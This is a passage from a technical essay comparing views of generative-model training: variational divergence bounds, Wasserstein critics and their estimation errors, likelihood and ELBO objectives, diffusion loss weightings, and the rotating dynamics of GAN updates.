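The formula contains two densities that nobody can compute. The way around this is that a convex function is, at every point, equal to the highest of its tangent lines. The tangent line with slope $t$ is $tu-f^*(t)$, where $f^*(t)=\max_u\,(ut-f(u))$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. Therefore

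$$f(u)=\max_t\,\big(tu-f^*(t)\big).$$

Now put $u=p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_G(x)$ and let a function $T$ choose a slope $T(x)$ at each $x$. Any choice gives a line at or below $f$. The factor $p_G$ in the integral cancels the $p_G$ in the denominator, and we get

$$D_f(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_G)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[T(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[f^*(T(x))].$$

Both terms on the right are averages over samples, so the densities no longer appear. The two sides are equal when $T(x)=f'(p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_G(x))$, the slope of $f$ at the true ratio. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2010) derived this bound to estimate the divergence between two fixed distributions. Nowozin and colleagues used a neural network for $T$ and a generator to produce one of the two distributions.

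For the KL divergence, $f^*(t)=e^{t-1}$ and the best $T$ is $1+\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_G)$, which for the coin is 0.530 on heads and 1.916 on tails. The average of $T$ under $p_{\text{data}}$ is 1.223 and the average of $f^*(T)$ under $p_G$ is exactly 1, so the bound is 0.223, the same KL divergence we found earlier from the densities.

The original GAN is the case $T=\log D$ with $f(u)=u\log u-(u+1)\log(u+1)$. The conjugate of $f$ is $-\log(1-e^t)$, and substituting $T$ and this conjugate into the bound gives the value function $V$. The constant in $-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}$ appears because $f(1)=-\log 4$ rather than 0.

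In one dimension the method comes close to the true divergence. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians using five divergences, and could also compute the lowest achievable value of each by numerical integration. The trained network's value was below the true minimum every time, as it should be for a lower bound. It was 0.280 against 0.283 for KL, 0.123 against 0.128 for JS, and about 10% too low in the worst case, a symmetrised KL.

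### The Wasserstein distance

An f-divergence depends only on the ratio of the densities at each point, not on the distance between points. This causes problems when the distributions do not overlap.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with two parallel line segments. Fedus and colleagues later tested a version of this setup experimentally. The data are uniform on a vertical segment of length 1, and the generator has one parameter $\theta$ and produces the same segment shifted sideways by $\theta$. As before, the JS divergence is $\log 2$ at every nonzero gap, where both KL divergences are infinite. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Here it equals $|\theta|$, because every point must travel that far, so its gradient gives the direction to the data at every nonzero gap.

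To use this distance in training, we need to compute it from samples by a maximisation, as with f-divergences. Let $h$ be a function whose slope never exceeds 1, so that $h(x)-h(y)\le\lVert x-y\rVert$ for any two points (the technical term is 1-Lipschitz). Take any plan for moving the generated mass onto the data. Averaging the inequality over the plan shows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[h(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[h(x)]$$

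is at most the average distance the mass travels. Every such $h$ therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem adds that the best $h$ exactly matches the cheapest plan, so the Wasserstein distance is the maximum of this difference over all 1-Lipschitz functions.

A network used as $h$ is called a critic because it outputs an unbounded score rather than a probability. For the parallel lines with positive $\theta$, the best critic is minus the horizontal coordinate. It averages 0 on the data and $-\theta$ on the generated samples, a difference of exactly $\theta$. Without the limit on the slope, multiplying the critic by 10 would multiply the difference by 10, so there would be no maximum. If the limit is $K$ instead of 1, the maximum difference is $K$ times the Wasserstein distance.

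Arjovsky and colleagues proved an envelope result for this case too, so a frozen optimal critic gives the correct gradient. They also proved that the Wasserstein distance changes continuously with the generator's parameters whenever the generator itself does, which is false for JS and KL. They therefore advised training the critic as far as possible, because the gradient becomes more reliable as the critic approaches its optimum. In the original GAN, training the discriminator this way makes the minimax gradient vanish. They used five critic steps per generator step.

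They also argued that an optimal critic prevents mode collapse, because collapse comes from optimising the generator against a fixed discriminator. They saw no collapse in their experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the Wasserstein objective does not make the problem convex, does not by itself remove mode collapse, and does not guarantee that a neural critic has found the best function.

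Arjovsky and colleagues limited the network's slope by keeping every weight between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) points out that this rule excludes some functions whose slope is within the limit, and replaces it with the gradient penalty that Fedus and colleagues later added to the non-saturating GAN.

### Training on a lower bound

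All of these formulas involve a maximum that a real discriminator does not quite reach, so its estimate is at most the true divergence. For example, the partly trained coin discriminator gives an estimate of 0.035 for the JS divergence, whose true value is 0.051.

Variational autoencoders also train on a lower bound, but they raise a bound on the log-likelihood, which raises the lowest value the log-likelihood could have. A GAN generator lowers a lower bound on a divergence, which does not guarantee that the divergence itself falls. If the estimate falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the generator may have moved closer to the data, or it may have moved to a place where the current discriminator cannot detect the difference. The second happened when the coin generator switched to all tails, and its estimated divergence fell below zero while the true divergence quadrupled.

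The defence is that the discriminator keeps catching up with the generator. Nowozin and colleagues describe the standard algorithm as two loops, where the inner one tightens the bound and the outer one improves the generator. But they note that most people run the inner loop for a single step, and nothing ensures that one step is enough. Arjovsky and colleagues had a related problem, in that training sometimes became unstable when the critic's optimiser used momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. They suspected that the critic's constantly changing loss was the cause. A pure loss function would not depend on earlier generators.

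Goodfellow argues instead that GANs use supervised learning to estimate the ratio of two densities, and do not rely on a bound. The estimate can be wrong because of overfitting or underfitting, but enough data and perfect optimisation would in principle fix both. A variational autoencoder can keep a gap between its bound and the true likelihood even with infinite data and perfect optimisation, if one of its internal distributions is too simple. This is a fair point about the limit, but it does not help much with a particular run, where nobody knows how far the discriminator is from its optimum and where, as the coin example showed, the gradient becomes inaccurate before the loss does.

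### What a limited discriminator measures

More training does not help if the network cannot represent the optimal discriminator. Mescheder and colleagues concede that training then "no longer minimize[s] the correct divergence", but reply that a restricted class of discriminators still defines some divergence. This is true by their definition, which requires only that a divergence be zero when the two distributions are equal, so it may also be zero when they differ.

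Suppose the data are −1 and +1 with equal probability, and the generator always produces 0. Suppose also that the discriminator computes a score that is linear in $x$ and then converts it to a probability. Any slope that raises the score at +1 lowers it by the same amount at −1, so the best this discriminator can do is output 0.5 everywhere. The value it achieves is −1.386, the same as for a perfect generator, although the JS divergence is at its maximum of $\log 2$.

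*A Convex Duality Framework for GANs* (Farnia and Tse, 2018) shows that when the discriminators are restricted to a linear space, the generator minimises its JS divergence to the nearest distribution that agrees with the data on every average those discriminators can compute. Neural networks do not form such a space, but Farnia and Tse extend the result to weighted averages of many networks. In the example, the only average is the mean. A generator that always produces 0 has the right mean, so this divergence is zero.

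Real discriminators can compute far more averages than this, but they still miss some differences between distributions. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) defined the neural net distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average output that any network of a given architecture, with $p$ parameters, can produce between them. They proved that about $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for the distance between the samples to be within $\varepsilon$ of the distance between the full distributions. This holds because the number of meaningfully different discriminators of a given size is limited, so a moderate sample gives nearly the right average output for all of them at once.

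The same theorem implies that a generator that only reproduces that many memorised training images is also within $\varepsilon$ of the data. No discriminator with $p$ parameters can detect this, even with more training examples, because the discriminator's capacity is the limiting factor.

A follow-up, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), looked for this effect in trained networks. It used one generator design, varied the number of channels in a five-layer convolutional discriminator, and measured diversity by looking for near-duplicates in batches of generated images. Diversity grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. With the two smallest discriminators, a batch of 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time. A generator that produced $N$ distinct images equally often would repeat itself that often only if $N$ were about 115,000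 or less. The paper calls the test crude, and a discriminator's size affects how it trains as well as what it can represent, but the trend is in the direction Arora and colleagues predicted.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that a neural distance of exactly zero implies equal distributions, provided that weighted sums of the discriminators can approximate any bounded continuous function. It finds that several GANs in use already meet this condition. This is compatible with the results above because training never reaches exactly zero, and a distance of 0.01 still leaves room for a generator with very little variety.

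### Why a weaker distance may be better

The main advantage of the restriction, according to Arora and colleagues, is that the neural net distance passes a test that JS and Wasserstein fail. The JS divergence between a high-dimensional Gaussian and a list of its own samples is $\log 2$, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. A discriminator powerful enough to compute either of these on the training data would mostly be measuring which examples happened to be in the training set. Arora and colleagues add that if human vision is a network of moderate capacity, a small neural net distance is enough for images to look realistic to people, even if the generator has not learned the true distribution.

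A restricted discriminator can also supply a gradient where the unrestricted divergence has none. Return to the parallel lines and the original value function, but let the slope of the discriminator's score be at most 1. For a gap of $\theta$, the best scores are $\theta/2$ on the data and $-\theta/2$ on the generated line, which gives

$$V=-2\log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big).$$

The last column of the table converts this value into an estimate of the JS divergence.

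| Gap | JS divergence | Wasserstein distance | JS estimate with slope at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.614 |

The last column is a poor estimate of the JS divergence, but it is much better to train on than the JS column because it falls steadily as the lines approach each other. The slope of $V$ is 0.38 at a gap of 1 and still 0.08 at a gap of 5.

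Farnia and Tse proved a general version. When the discriminator's slope is limited, the original GAN minimises a hybrid of the two distances, which uses the Wasserstein distance to measure the movement of some of the mass and the JS divergence to measure the mismatch that remains. This hybrid changes continuously with the generator, so the divergence view can explain why gradient penalties help GANs whose losses aren't based on the Wasserstein distance. The explanation would also apply to the unpenalised GAN of Fedus and colleagues if its small discriminator ended up with a limited slope anyway.

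Designers sometimes restrict what the discriminator can see. Isola describes one that judges overlapping patches of an image instead of the whole. It has fewer parameters, runs faster, gets more training examples from each image and works on images of any size. But it cannot detect mistakes that show up only when comparing distant parts of the image, so the patch size helps determine which mistakes the loss function penalizes.

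This defence replaces the precise claim that GANs minimise the JS divergence with the claim that they minimise whatever distance the discriminator network can detect. The new claim is closer to the truth, but we can derive fewer predictions from it because we usually cannot compute that distance independently.

### Estimates from trained critics

The Wasserstein case is easier to test because, for a finite set of images, a computer can find the optimal transport plan, use it to calculate the exact Wasserstein distance, and compare that distance with the critic's estimate.

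Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, compared the estimates of several kinds of critic with the true distance. In one experiment, they took two sets of 512 photographs from CIFAR-10, with a true distance of 24.78 between them, and trained simple critics on batches of 64. A critic with clipped weights estimated 2.34, and one with a gradient penalty estimated 3.59. Training on all 512 images at once raised the estimates to 4.00 and 11.10.

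A third method, the c-transform, did far better, with 24.16 from the small batches. It drops the limit on the slope and gives each generated image $y$ the score $\min_x\,(\lVert x-y\rVert-h(x))$, where $x$ runs over the real images in the batch. This guarantees that the scores of a real and a generated image never add up to more than the distance between them, so the constraint always holds within the batch.

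These critics trained for only 500 steps, but large errors remain after much longer training. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) fixed two sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a true distance of 41.21, and gave a critic with a gradient penalty 300,000 updates. During GAN training, a critic typically gets ten or fewer before the generator changes. They also divided each estimate by the steepest slope they found in the critic, to correct for any violation of the limit. The estimates were still about ten times too small across a range of settings. On a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, where sampling error is negligible, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the normalised loss.

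An estimate that is always ten times too small would be harmless, since the generator needs only the direction of the gradient. The more damaging result is that accurate critics can train worse generators. Mallasto and colleagues trained face generators with each method and checked the estimates during training. The c-transform tracked the true distance between batches closely but produced blurry faces that looked like averages of several people, while the gradient penalty tracked it badly and produced the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better architecture at higher resolution and got the same result.

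This is partly because the distance between two batches is a poor estimate of the distance between two distributions. The error shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the batch size and $d$ the dimension of the data. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of batches from one 20-dimensional Gaussian, so that the true distance was zero, and extrapolated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. The batch distance can also be smaller for a worse generator. They found that a set of blurry cluster centres was on average closer to a batch of real images than another random batch of real images was. A generator that minimised this distance perfectly would therefore learn to produce blurry images.

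They trace the rest of the problem to the method's pixel-by-pixel measure of distance between images. Two sharp photographs of similar faces can be far apart by this measure, while a blurred average is fairly close to both.

So it is hard to argue that Wasserstein GANs succeed by minimising the Wasserstein distance. A critic with limited slope may still be computing some other distance that suits images better. Stanczuk and colleagues go further and argue that one has to study the alternating updates as well as the loss.

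### Reading a critic's loss

Arjovsky and colleagues presented the critic's loss as a practical benefit of their method because it falls as the samples improve. In their experiments on small photographs of bedrooms, a convolutional critic's loss fell as the images got better, both for a convolutional generator and for a simpler one. In a third run, which failed because of a high learning rate, neither the loss nor the images changed. For the original GAN, they plotted the discriminator's estimate of the JS divergence. It stayed flat or rose, often close to its ceiling of $\log 2$, even while the convolutional generator's images improved.

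In Stanczuk and colleagues' face experiment with a gradient penalty, however, the images improved but the critic's loss did not fall. They attribute this to the loss reflecting how the generator is doing relative to the critic. If the critic improves at the same time, it underestimates the true distance by less, so the loss curve can stay flat even as that distance falls.

The two findings suggest that a falling loss is reasonable evidence of progress within one run if the critic is close to its optimum and its architecture, slope limit and number of steps stay the same. To check whether the critic is close enough, one can freeze the generator and train the critic for longer. If the estimate rises, the earlier value was too low, and part of the fall may have occurred because the critic had moved further from its optimum. Losses from runs with different critics are not comparable, as Arjovsky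 and colleagues warned, because each architecture gives the loss its own unknown scale.

High loss values are also more trustworthy than low ones. If a critic with a known slope limit gives clearly different average scores to real and generated samples it has not trained on, the gap sets a minimum on how much the two distributions differ, apart from sampling error. If the gap is small, the generator may be good or the critic may be weak, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

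## The third view: maximum likelihood is easier to reason about

Maximum likelihood training uses no second network, so a low loss cannot result from a weak critic. Researchers can also evaluate the same loss on data the model has never seen.

### Reading a likelihood curve

If an update moves the coin generator from 80% heads to 70%, its expected loss falls from 0.916 nats to 0.780, and the KL divergence falls by the same amount. No other network can raise the loss again.

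The loss on held-out data also reveals memorisation, since it rises while the training loss keeps falling. It allows comparison between two models with very different designs, because the entropy of the data is the lowest expected loss either can achieve. However, the data must have the same form for both. Pixels, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a continuous density can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating in narrow spikes at those values. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) recommend adding uniform noise to the pixels, which prevents this.

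A fixed loss lets engineers partly automate the supervision of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a program that checked the largest model's training loss every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 in at least one of them, the program restarted the run from a checkpoint saved before the jump. In one episode the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and after a rollback the run passed the same steps normally. The same rule would give false alarms on a GAN, where the generator's loss can rise just because the discriminator has improved.

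The thresholds work only while the data stay the same. Halfway through training, the engineers changed the mix of text, and the average loss jumped from 0.88 to 1.10. It ended at 0.98 after another 8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models predict). The new text had a different entropy, so losses from before and after the change are not comparable. The model had not become worse, although its final loss was above 0.88.

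Loss curves are also fairly predictable. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models trained on the same text, with settings scaled to their size. Dividing each model's loss by its final value gave nearly the same curve for all four, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On its scale, repeating the last observed value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, and a curve-fitting method that used no details of the experiment scored 0.62. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs, the best language model scored 0.43 and the curve-fitting method 0.13. The study included no GANs, but reinforcement learning resembles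 GAN training in that the training examples change as the model changes.

No forecaster reliably identified failing runs in advance, so a healthy early curve doesn't guarantee that a run will succeed. A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked individual tokens in context and found that the loss on each tends to drop within a short stretch of training, at widely different times. The average looks gradual because it combines many of these drops.

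### Variational autoencoders: a bound on the likelihood

Many models have a likelihood that is too expensive to compute. A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a random latent vector $z$ and then draws an image from $p(x\mid z)$, using a network called the decoder. The likelihood of an image is an average over every possible $z$. A second network, the encoder, therefore supplies a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over the latent vectors that might have produced $x$, and

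$$\log p(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))}_{\text{evidence lower bound (ELBO)}}+\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)).$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it is never negative, so the ELBO is at most the log-likelihood. Training involves two networks, as in a GAN, but both maximise the ELBO. If the negative ELBO on held-out images averages 100 nats, their average negative log-likelihood is at most 100 nats.

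The ELBO curve does not separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, trained a VAE on handwritten digits and compared a tighter relative of the ELBO with a slower, more accurate estimate of the likelihood. On test images, the bound was 826 nats and the estimate was 991. These are log-likelihoods, so higher is better, and they are positive because a density can exceed 1. After 200 epochs the bound began to get worse while the estimate held steady, which suggests that the encoder was overfitting more than the decoder, though someone watching only the bound would have thought the decoder was getting worse.

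### Diffusion and flow matching: a weighted regression

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, gives the loss for a popular variant called flow matching. The study mixes a clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_\sigma=(1-\sigma)x_0+\sigma\epsilon$, and a network $v$ learns to predict the direction from image to noise:

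$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(x_\sigma,\sigma)-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\rVert^2.$$

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps. (In practice $x_0$ is usually a compressed representation of the image, and the network also receives the text prompt.)

This is ordinary regression on a target that does not depend on the network. The minimum loss is above zero because many combinations of image and noise produce the same $x_\sigma$, and the best possible prediction is the average over those combinations. As with the entropy, nobody knows the exact value of this minimum.

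Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, worked out how such losses relate to likelihood. Let $\lambda$ be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and let $\hat\epsilon$ be the network's prediction of the noise. (A prediction of the direction can be converted into one.) Up to constants, all the common losses have the form

$$\frac12\int w(\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\rVert^2\,d\lambda,$$

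and differ only in the weighting $w$. A constant weight gives the negative ELBO. The table compares it with two weightings from practice, each scaled to equal 1 at $\lambda=0$.

| Noise level | ELBO | Noise prediction, cosine schedule | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=4$ (little noise) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| $\lambda=0$ (equal signal and noise) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\lambda=-4$ (mostly noise) | 1 | 0.27 | 7.4 |

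Both practical losses give less weight than the ELBO to almost clean images, where the remaining errors concern fine detail.

Kingma and Gao proved that the connection is closer if the weight never falls as noise increases. Let $t$ run from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and let $\mathcal{L}_t$ be the negative ELBO, up to a constant, for images that already contain noise at level $t$. The prediction error at each level is proportional to the rate at which $\mathcal{L}_t$ changes, so integration by parts turns the loss into

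$$\int_0^1\frac{dw}{dt}\,\mathcal{L}_t\,dt+w_0\,\mathcal{L}_0+\text{constant},$$

where $w_0$ is the weight on clean images. If $dw/dt$ is never negative, this is an average of negative ELBOs over differently noised copies of the data. Flow matching meets the condition. Noise prediction with the cosine schedule does not, because its weight falls again at high noise. Some $\mathcal{L}_t$ then have negative coefficients, and the loss could fall while the bound at those noise levels gets worse. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) rederives the theorem and discusses this non-monotonic case.

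A flow-matching loss is therefore a fixed objective, but a 0.1 drop in the loss does not mean the KL divergence on clean images has dropped by 0.1. The weight $w_0$ is usually tiny. Losses with different weightings are also not comparable.

Meeting the theorem's condition does not seem to hurt image quality. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, Kingma and Gao replaced the noise-prediction weighting with one that met the condition, and FID improved from 1.85 to 1.68. A similar change to a stronger baseline left FID at 1.43. But the successful weightings were all uneven, so these results do not favour the plain ELBO.

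### Training in 2026

Developers of language models still use most of their computing power for maximum-likelihood training. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Its developers then used reinforcement learning on tasks such as search and tool use, where a verifier scored the outcome, and fine-tuning on demonstrations. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that such later stages mainly make a useful answer more likely on the first attempt, and add little to what the model can do given many attempts.

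Flow matching is now a standard choice for image generation, and every model in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* uses it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Flow Models* that GANs have fallen out of favour because they are unstable and hard to scale. They attribute these problems partly to the lack of a single target. Infinitely many functions turn the same noise into the same distribution of images, and a GAN's objective does not specify which one to learn, so the generator keeps drifting. In flow matching, the formula for mixing image and noise determines which function the model should learn.

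Adversarial training is still used as a finishing step. Flow-matching models are slow because they need many steps per image, and models trained to take only a few steps tend to produce slightly blurry images. Lin and colleagues note that many of the best few-step generators use a discriminator for final refinement.

### Good likelihood with bad samples

Likelihood has a serious weakness as a measure of sample quality. Theis and colleagues take a good image model $p$ and a useless one $q$ that outputs white noise, and combine them into a model that draws from $p$ 1% of the time and from $q$ 99% of the time. For any image,

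$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\big]\;\ge\;\log\big[0.01\,p(x)\big]=\log p(x)-\log 100.$$

The noise lowers the log-likelihood by at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats per image. Models' log-likelihoods on the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats. Each of these images contains 3,072 numbers, so the noise lowers the log-likelihood by at most about 0.0015 nats per number.

The coin example shows why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose the data are sequences of 1,000 fair flips, and the model produces such a sequence 1% of the time and 1,000 heads the other 99%. Its loss on real sequences is about 697.8 nats, compared with 693.1 for a perfect model, even though almost every sample is absurd. With a single flip per sample, the same mixture would have a loss of 2.65 nats instead of 0.69. The JS divergence for the long sequences is 0.665, which is 96% of its maximum, so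 a GAN's discriminator would detect the problem immediately.

A model can also produce excellent samples but assign very low likelihood to new images, for example if it stores the training images and adds imperceptible noise. Likelihood on held-out images reveals this kind of memorising, but Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator of limited size can miss it.

Theis and colleagues also combine the two tricks. If $q$ reproduces training images instead of noise, 99% of the samples look real and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. Likelihood alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's samples are good or worthless.

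They do not conclude that likelihood is a bad measure. It is a good measure of how well a model can fill in or compress images, but drawing samples is a different task. The noisy mixture would fill in a missing patch of a real image almost as well as $p$ alone, because the visible part is so much more probable under $p$ than under noise. A compression program based on the mixture would need at most 6.6 extra bits per image.

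### Estimating a GAN's likelihood

The density of a typical GAN generator is zero at almost every image and infinite on the thin surface of images it can produce. To get a usable likelihood, Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise of fixed variance to the generator's output. They then used annealed importance sampling, which moves random latent vectors through 10,000 intermediate distributions towards those that could have produced a given image. The weights accumulated along the way give an estimate of the image's likelihood.

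They trained the same decoder designs as VAEs and as GANs on handwritten digits. The table gives average log-likelihoods in nats.

| Model | Test images | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 latent numbers | 991 | 1,299 |
| GAN, 50 latent numbers | 627 | 648 |
| VAE, 10 latent numbers | 705 | 791 |
| GAN, 10 latent numbers | 329 | 347 |

Wu and colleagues could not see a difference in quality between the two GANs' samples, although their log-likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. The small gap in log-likelihood between training and test images is evidence that the GANs were not memorising. The larger GAN produced digits in the wrong proportions, with 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples. But getting a digit's frequency wrong by a factor of ten lowers the log-likelihood by at most 2.3 nats, far less than the 364 nats between this GAN and the VAE. Both GANs also failed to reproduce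 some training digits from any latent vector the method found, so they were probably missing finer variations in handwriting.

The added noise is a weak point in this method. *Entropic GANs meet VAEs* (2018) argues that Gaussian noise may be unsuitable in high dimensions, and instead studies a modified GAN whose objective is a lower bound on likelihood. Wu and colleagues had checked whether a better noise model would close the gap. The better model raised the larger GAN's figure by 79 nats on validation images, so the VAE's lead is probably real.

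Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, applied the same approach to much stronger generators. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 1.88 and a log-likelihood of −7.27 bits per dimension. A diffusion model had a slightly worse FID, 2.92, but a far better log-likelihood, −2.99. The diffusion model's likelihood came from a different method, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Comparing two GANs avoids this problem. BigGAN had a worse FID than StyleGAN-XL, 8.7, but a better log-likelihood, −6.68.

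### "Does this sample look real?"

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argues that likelihood is the wrong objective for anyone who only wants realistic samples. Maximum likelihood measures how probable real examples are under the model, whereas a person judging samples considers how plausible the model's output is as a real example.

He assumes that viewers know the true distribution and that a sample looks worse the more it surprises them. The average surprise is $-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\log p_{\text{data}}(x)$. A model that minimised this alone would produce only the most probable image, so he adds a reward for variety, the entropy of the model's output. The combined loss is the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$.

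A generator that is meant to imitate a fair coin but produces only heads still makes plausible samples. Their average surprise under the true distribution is 0.693, the same as for a perfect generator. The reverse KL is also 0.693, all of it due to the missing variety, whereas the KL divergence from data to model is infinite because the model gives tails zero probability. Maximum likelihood minimizes this second divergence, so a model too simple to match the data will cover everything, even if some of its samples are implausible.

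Huszár recommended adversarial training as the best available compromise, since the JS divergence lies between the two KL divergences. He also warned that adversarial training was sensitive to its settings and that nobody knew how to apply it to discrete data such as text. His assumptions about viewers are crude, because a person looking at one image at a time cannot notice missing variety. The entropy term therefore describes what a designer wants more than what a viewer sees.

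### Correcting a known objective

Defenders of likelihood can accept all of this and reply that a clear objective with known defects is easier to correct. Huszár's own paper contains an example. A language model trains on real text but generates from its own previous words, so one odd word can lead to more. Scheduled sampling was meant to fix this by sometimes feeding the model its own words during training, and it contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest. Huszár wrote out its objective for a two-word sequence and showed that the true distribution does not minimise it. In the extreme case, the best model ignores the first word when predicting the second. He could show this because he could write down the method's objective and work out what minimises it.

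Kingma and Gao changed the weight on each noise level in a diffusion model's loss, could state exactly how the new loss related to the ELBO, and then measured the effect on FID. A GAN designer who changes the discriminator usually cannot work out the new objective this precisely.

Reweighting, reinforcement learning and adversarial refinement all improve outputs by moving away from plain likelihood, so the final model is often trained with a loss that is harder to interpret. Developers can still compute a language model's held-out likelihood after any of these stages, but they need separate tests to judge the quality of its answers.

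## The fourth view: the joint updates matter more than the objective

On the fourth view, what a GAN learns depends mainly on how the two networks' updates interact. The game, divergence and likelihood views all start from an objective and treat the training algorithm as a way to reach its solution. But when two algorithms have the same objective and equilibrium, one can approach that equilibrium while the other moves away from it.

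### A game that spirals outwards

The simplest example is $\min_x\max_y\,xy$. One player chooses $x$ to minimize the product, and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where the product stays at zero if either player moves alone.

If both players take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same time, $x$ becomes $x-hy$ and $y$ becomes $y+hx$. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

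$$(x-hy)^2+(y+hx)^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $h=0.1$, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1.005, and after 100 steps it is 1.64 times as large. A smaller step slows this spiral, but no step size makes it turn inwards. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium forever. If they take turns, with $y$ responding to the new value of $x$, they stay in a bounded loop (for $h$ below 2) but still don't converge.

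### Rotation and step size

Mescheder and colleagues explained this behaviour by combining both players' updates into one vector field, which gives the direction in which each pair $(x,y)$ moves. Here the field is $(-y,x)$. Near an equilibrium, its behaviour depends on its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix describe the motion. A negative real part means the distance from the equilibrium shrinks, a positive one means it grows, and an imaginary part means rotation. The eigenvalues here are $\pm i$, so the motion is pure rotation. The update matrix for a step of size $h$ has eigenvalues $1\pm hi$, whose absolute value is $\sqrt{1+h^2}$, the same 1.005 as before.

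Gradient descent on a single loss cannot rotate in this way. Its Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. In a game, each player follows the gradient of a different loss, so the Jacobian loses this symmetry.

Rotation also causes trouble when there is some pull towards the equilibrium. For an eigenvalue with real part $-a$ and imaginary part $b$, the updates converge only if

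$$h<\frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

With $a=0.01$ and no rotation, training converges for any step size below 200. Setting $b=1$ lowers that limit to 0.02, and at half the new limit it takes about 14,000 steps to halve the distance to the equilibrium.

Mescheder and colleagues measured the eigenvalues for a small GAN trained on a ring of eight narrow clusters. Near the equilibrium, most had real parts close to zero, and under ordinary training the generator jumped from cluster to cluster. They then added a penalty to both players' losses, proportional to the squared length of the joint vector field. This method, called consensus optimisation, converged on the same data. In the $xy$ game with a step size of 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.1 makes each step shrink the distance to the equilibrium by 0.5% instead of increasing it by 0.5%.

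On CIFAR-10, both networks' losses fluctuated heavily under ordinary alternating updates and were almost constant under consensus optimisation. But consensus optimisation only slightly improved the final images' Inception score, which rates generated images using a trained classifier. Steady losses are therefore better evidence of stable updates than of good images.

### What a gradient penalty repairs

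Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same rotation in a GAN with only two parameters, the Dirac-GAN. All the data are at 0. The generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator's score at $x$ is $\psi x$, so its only parameter is a slope. The value function is

$$V=-\log 2-\log\big(1+e^{\psi\theta}\big).$$

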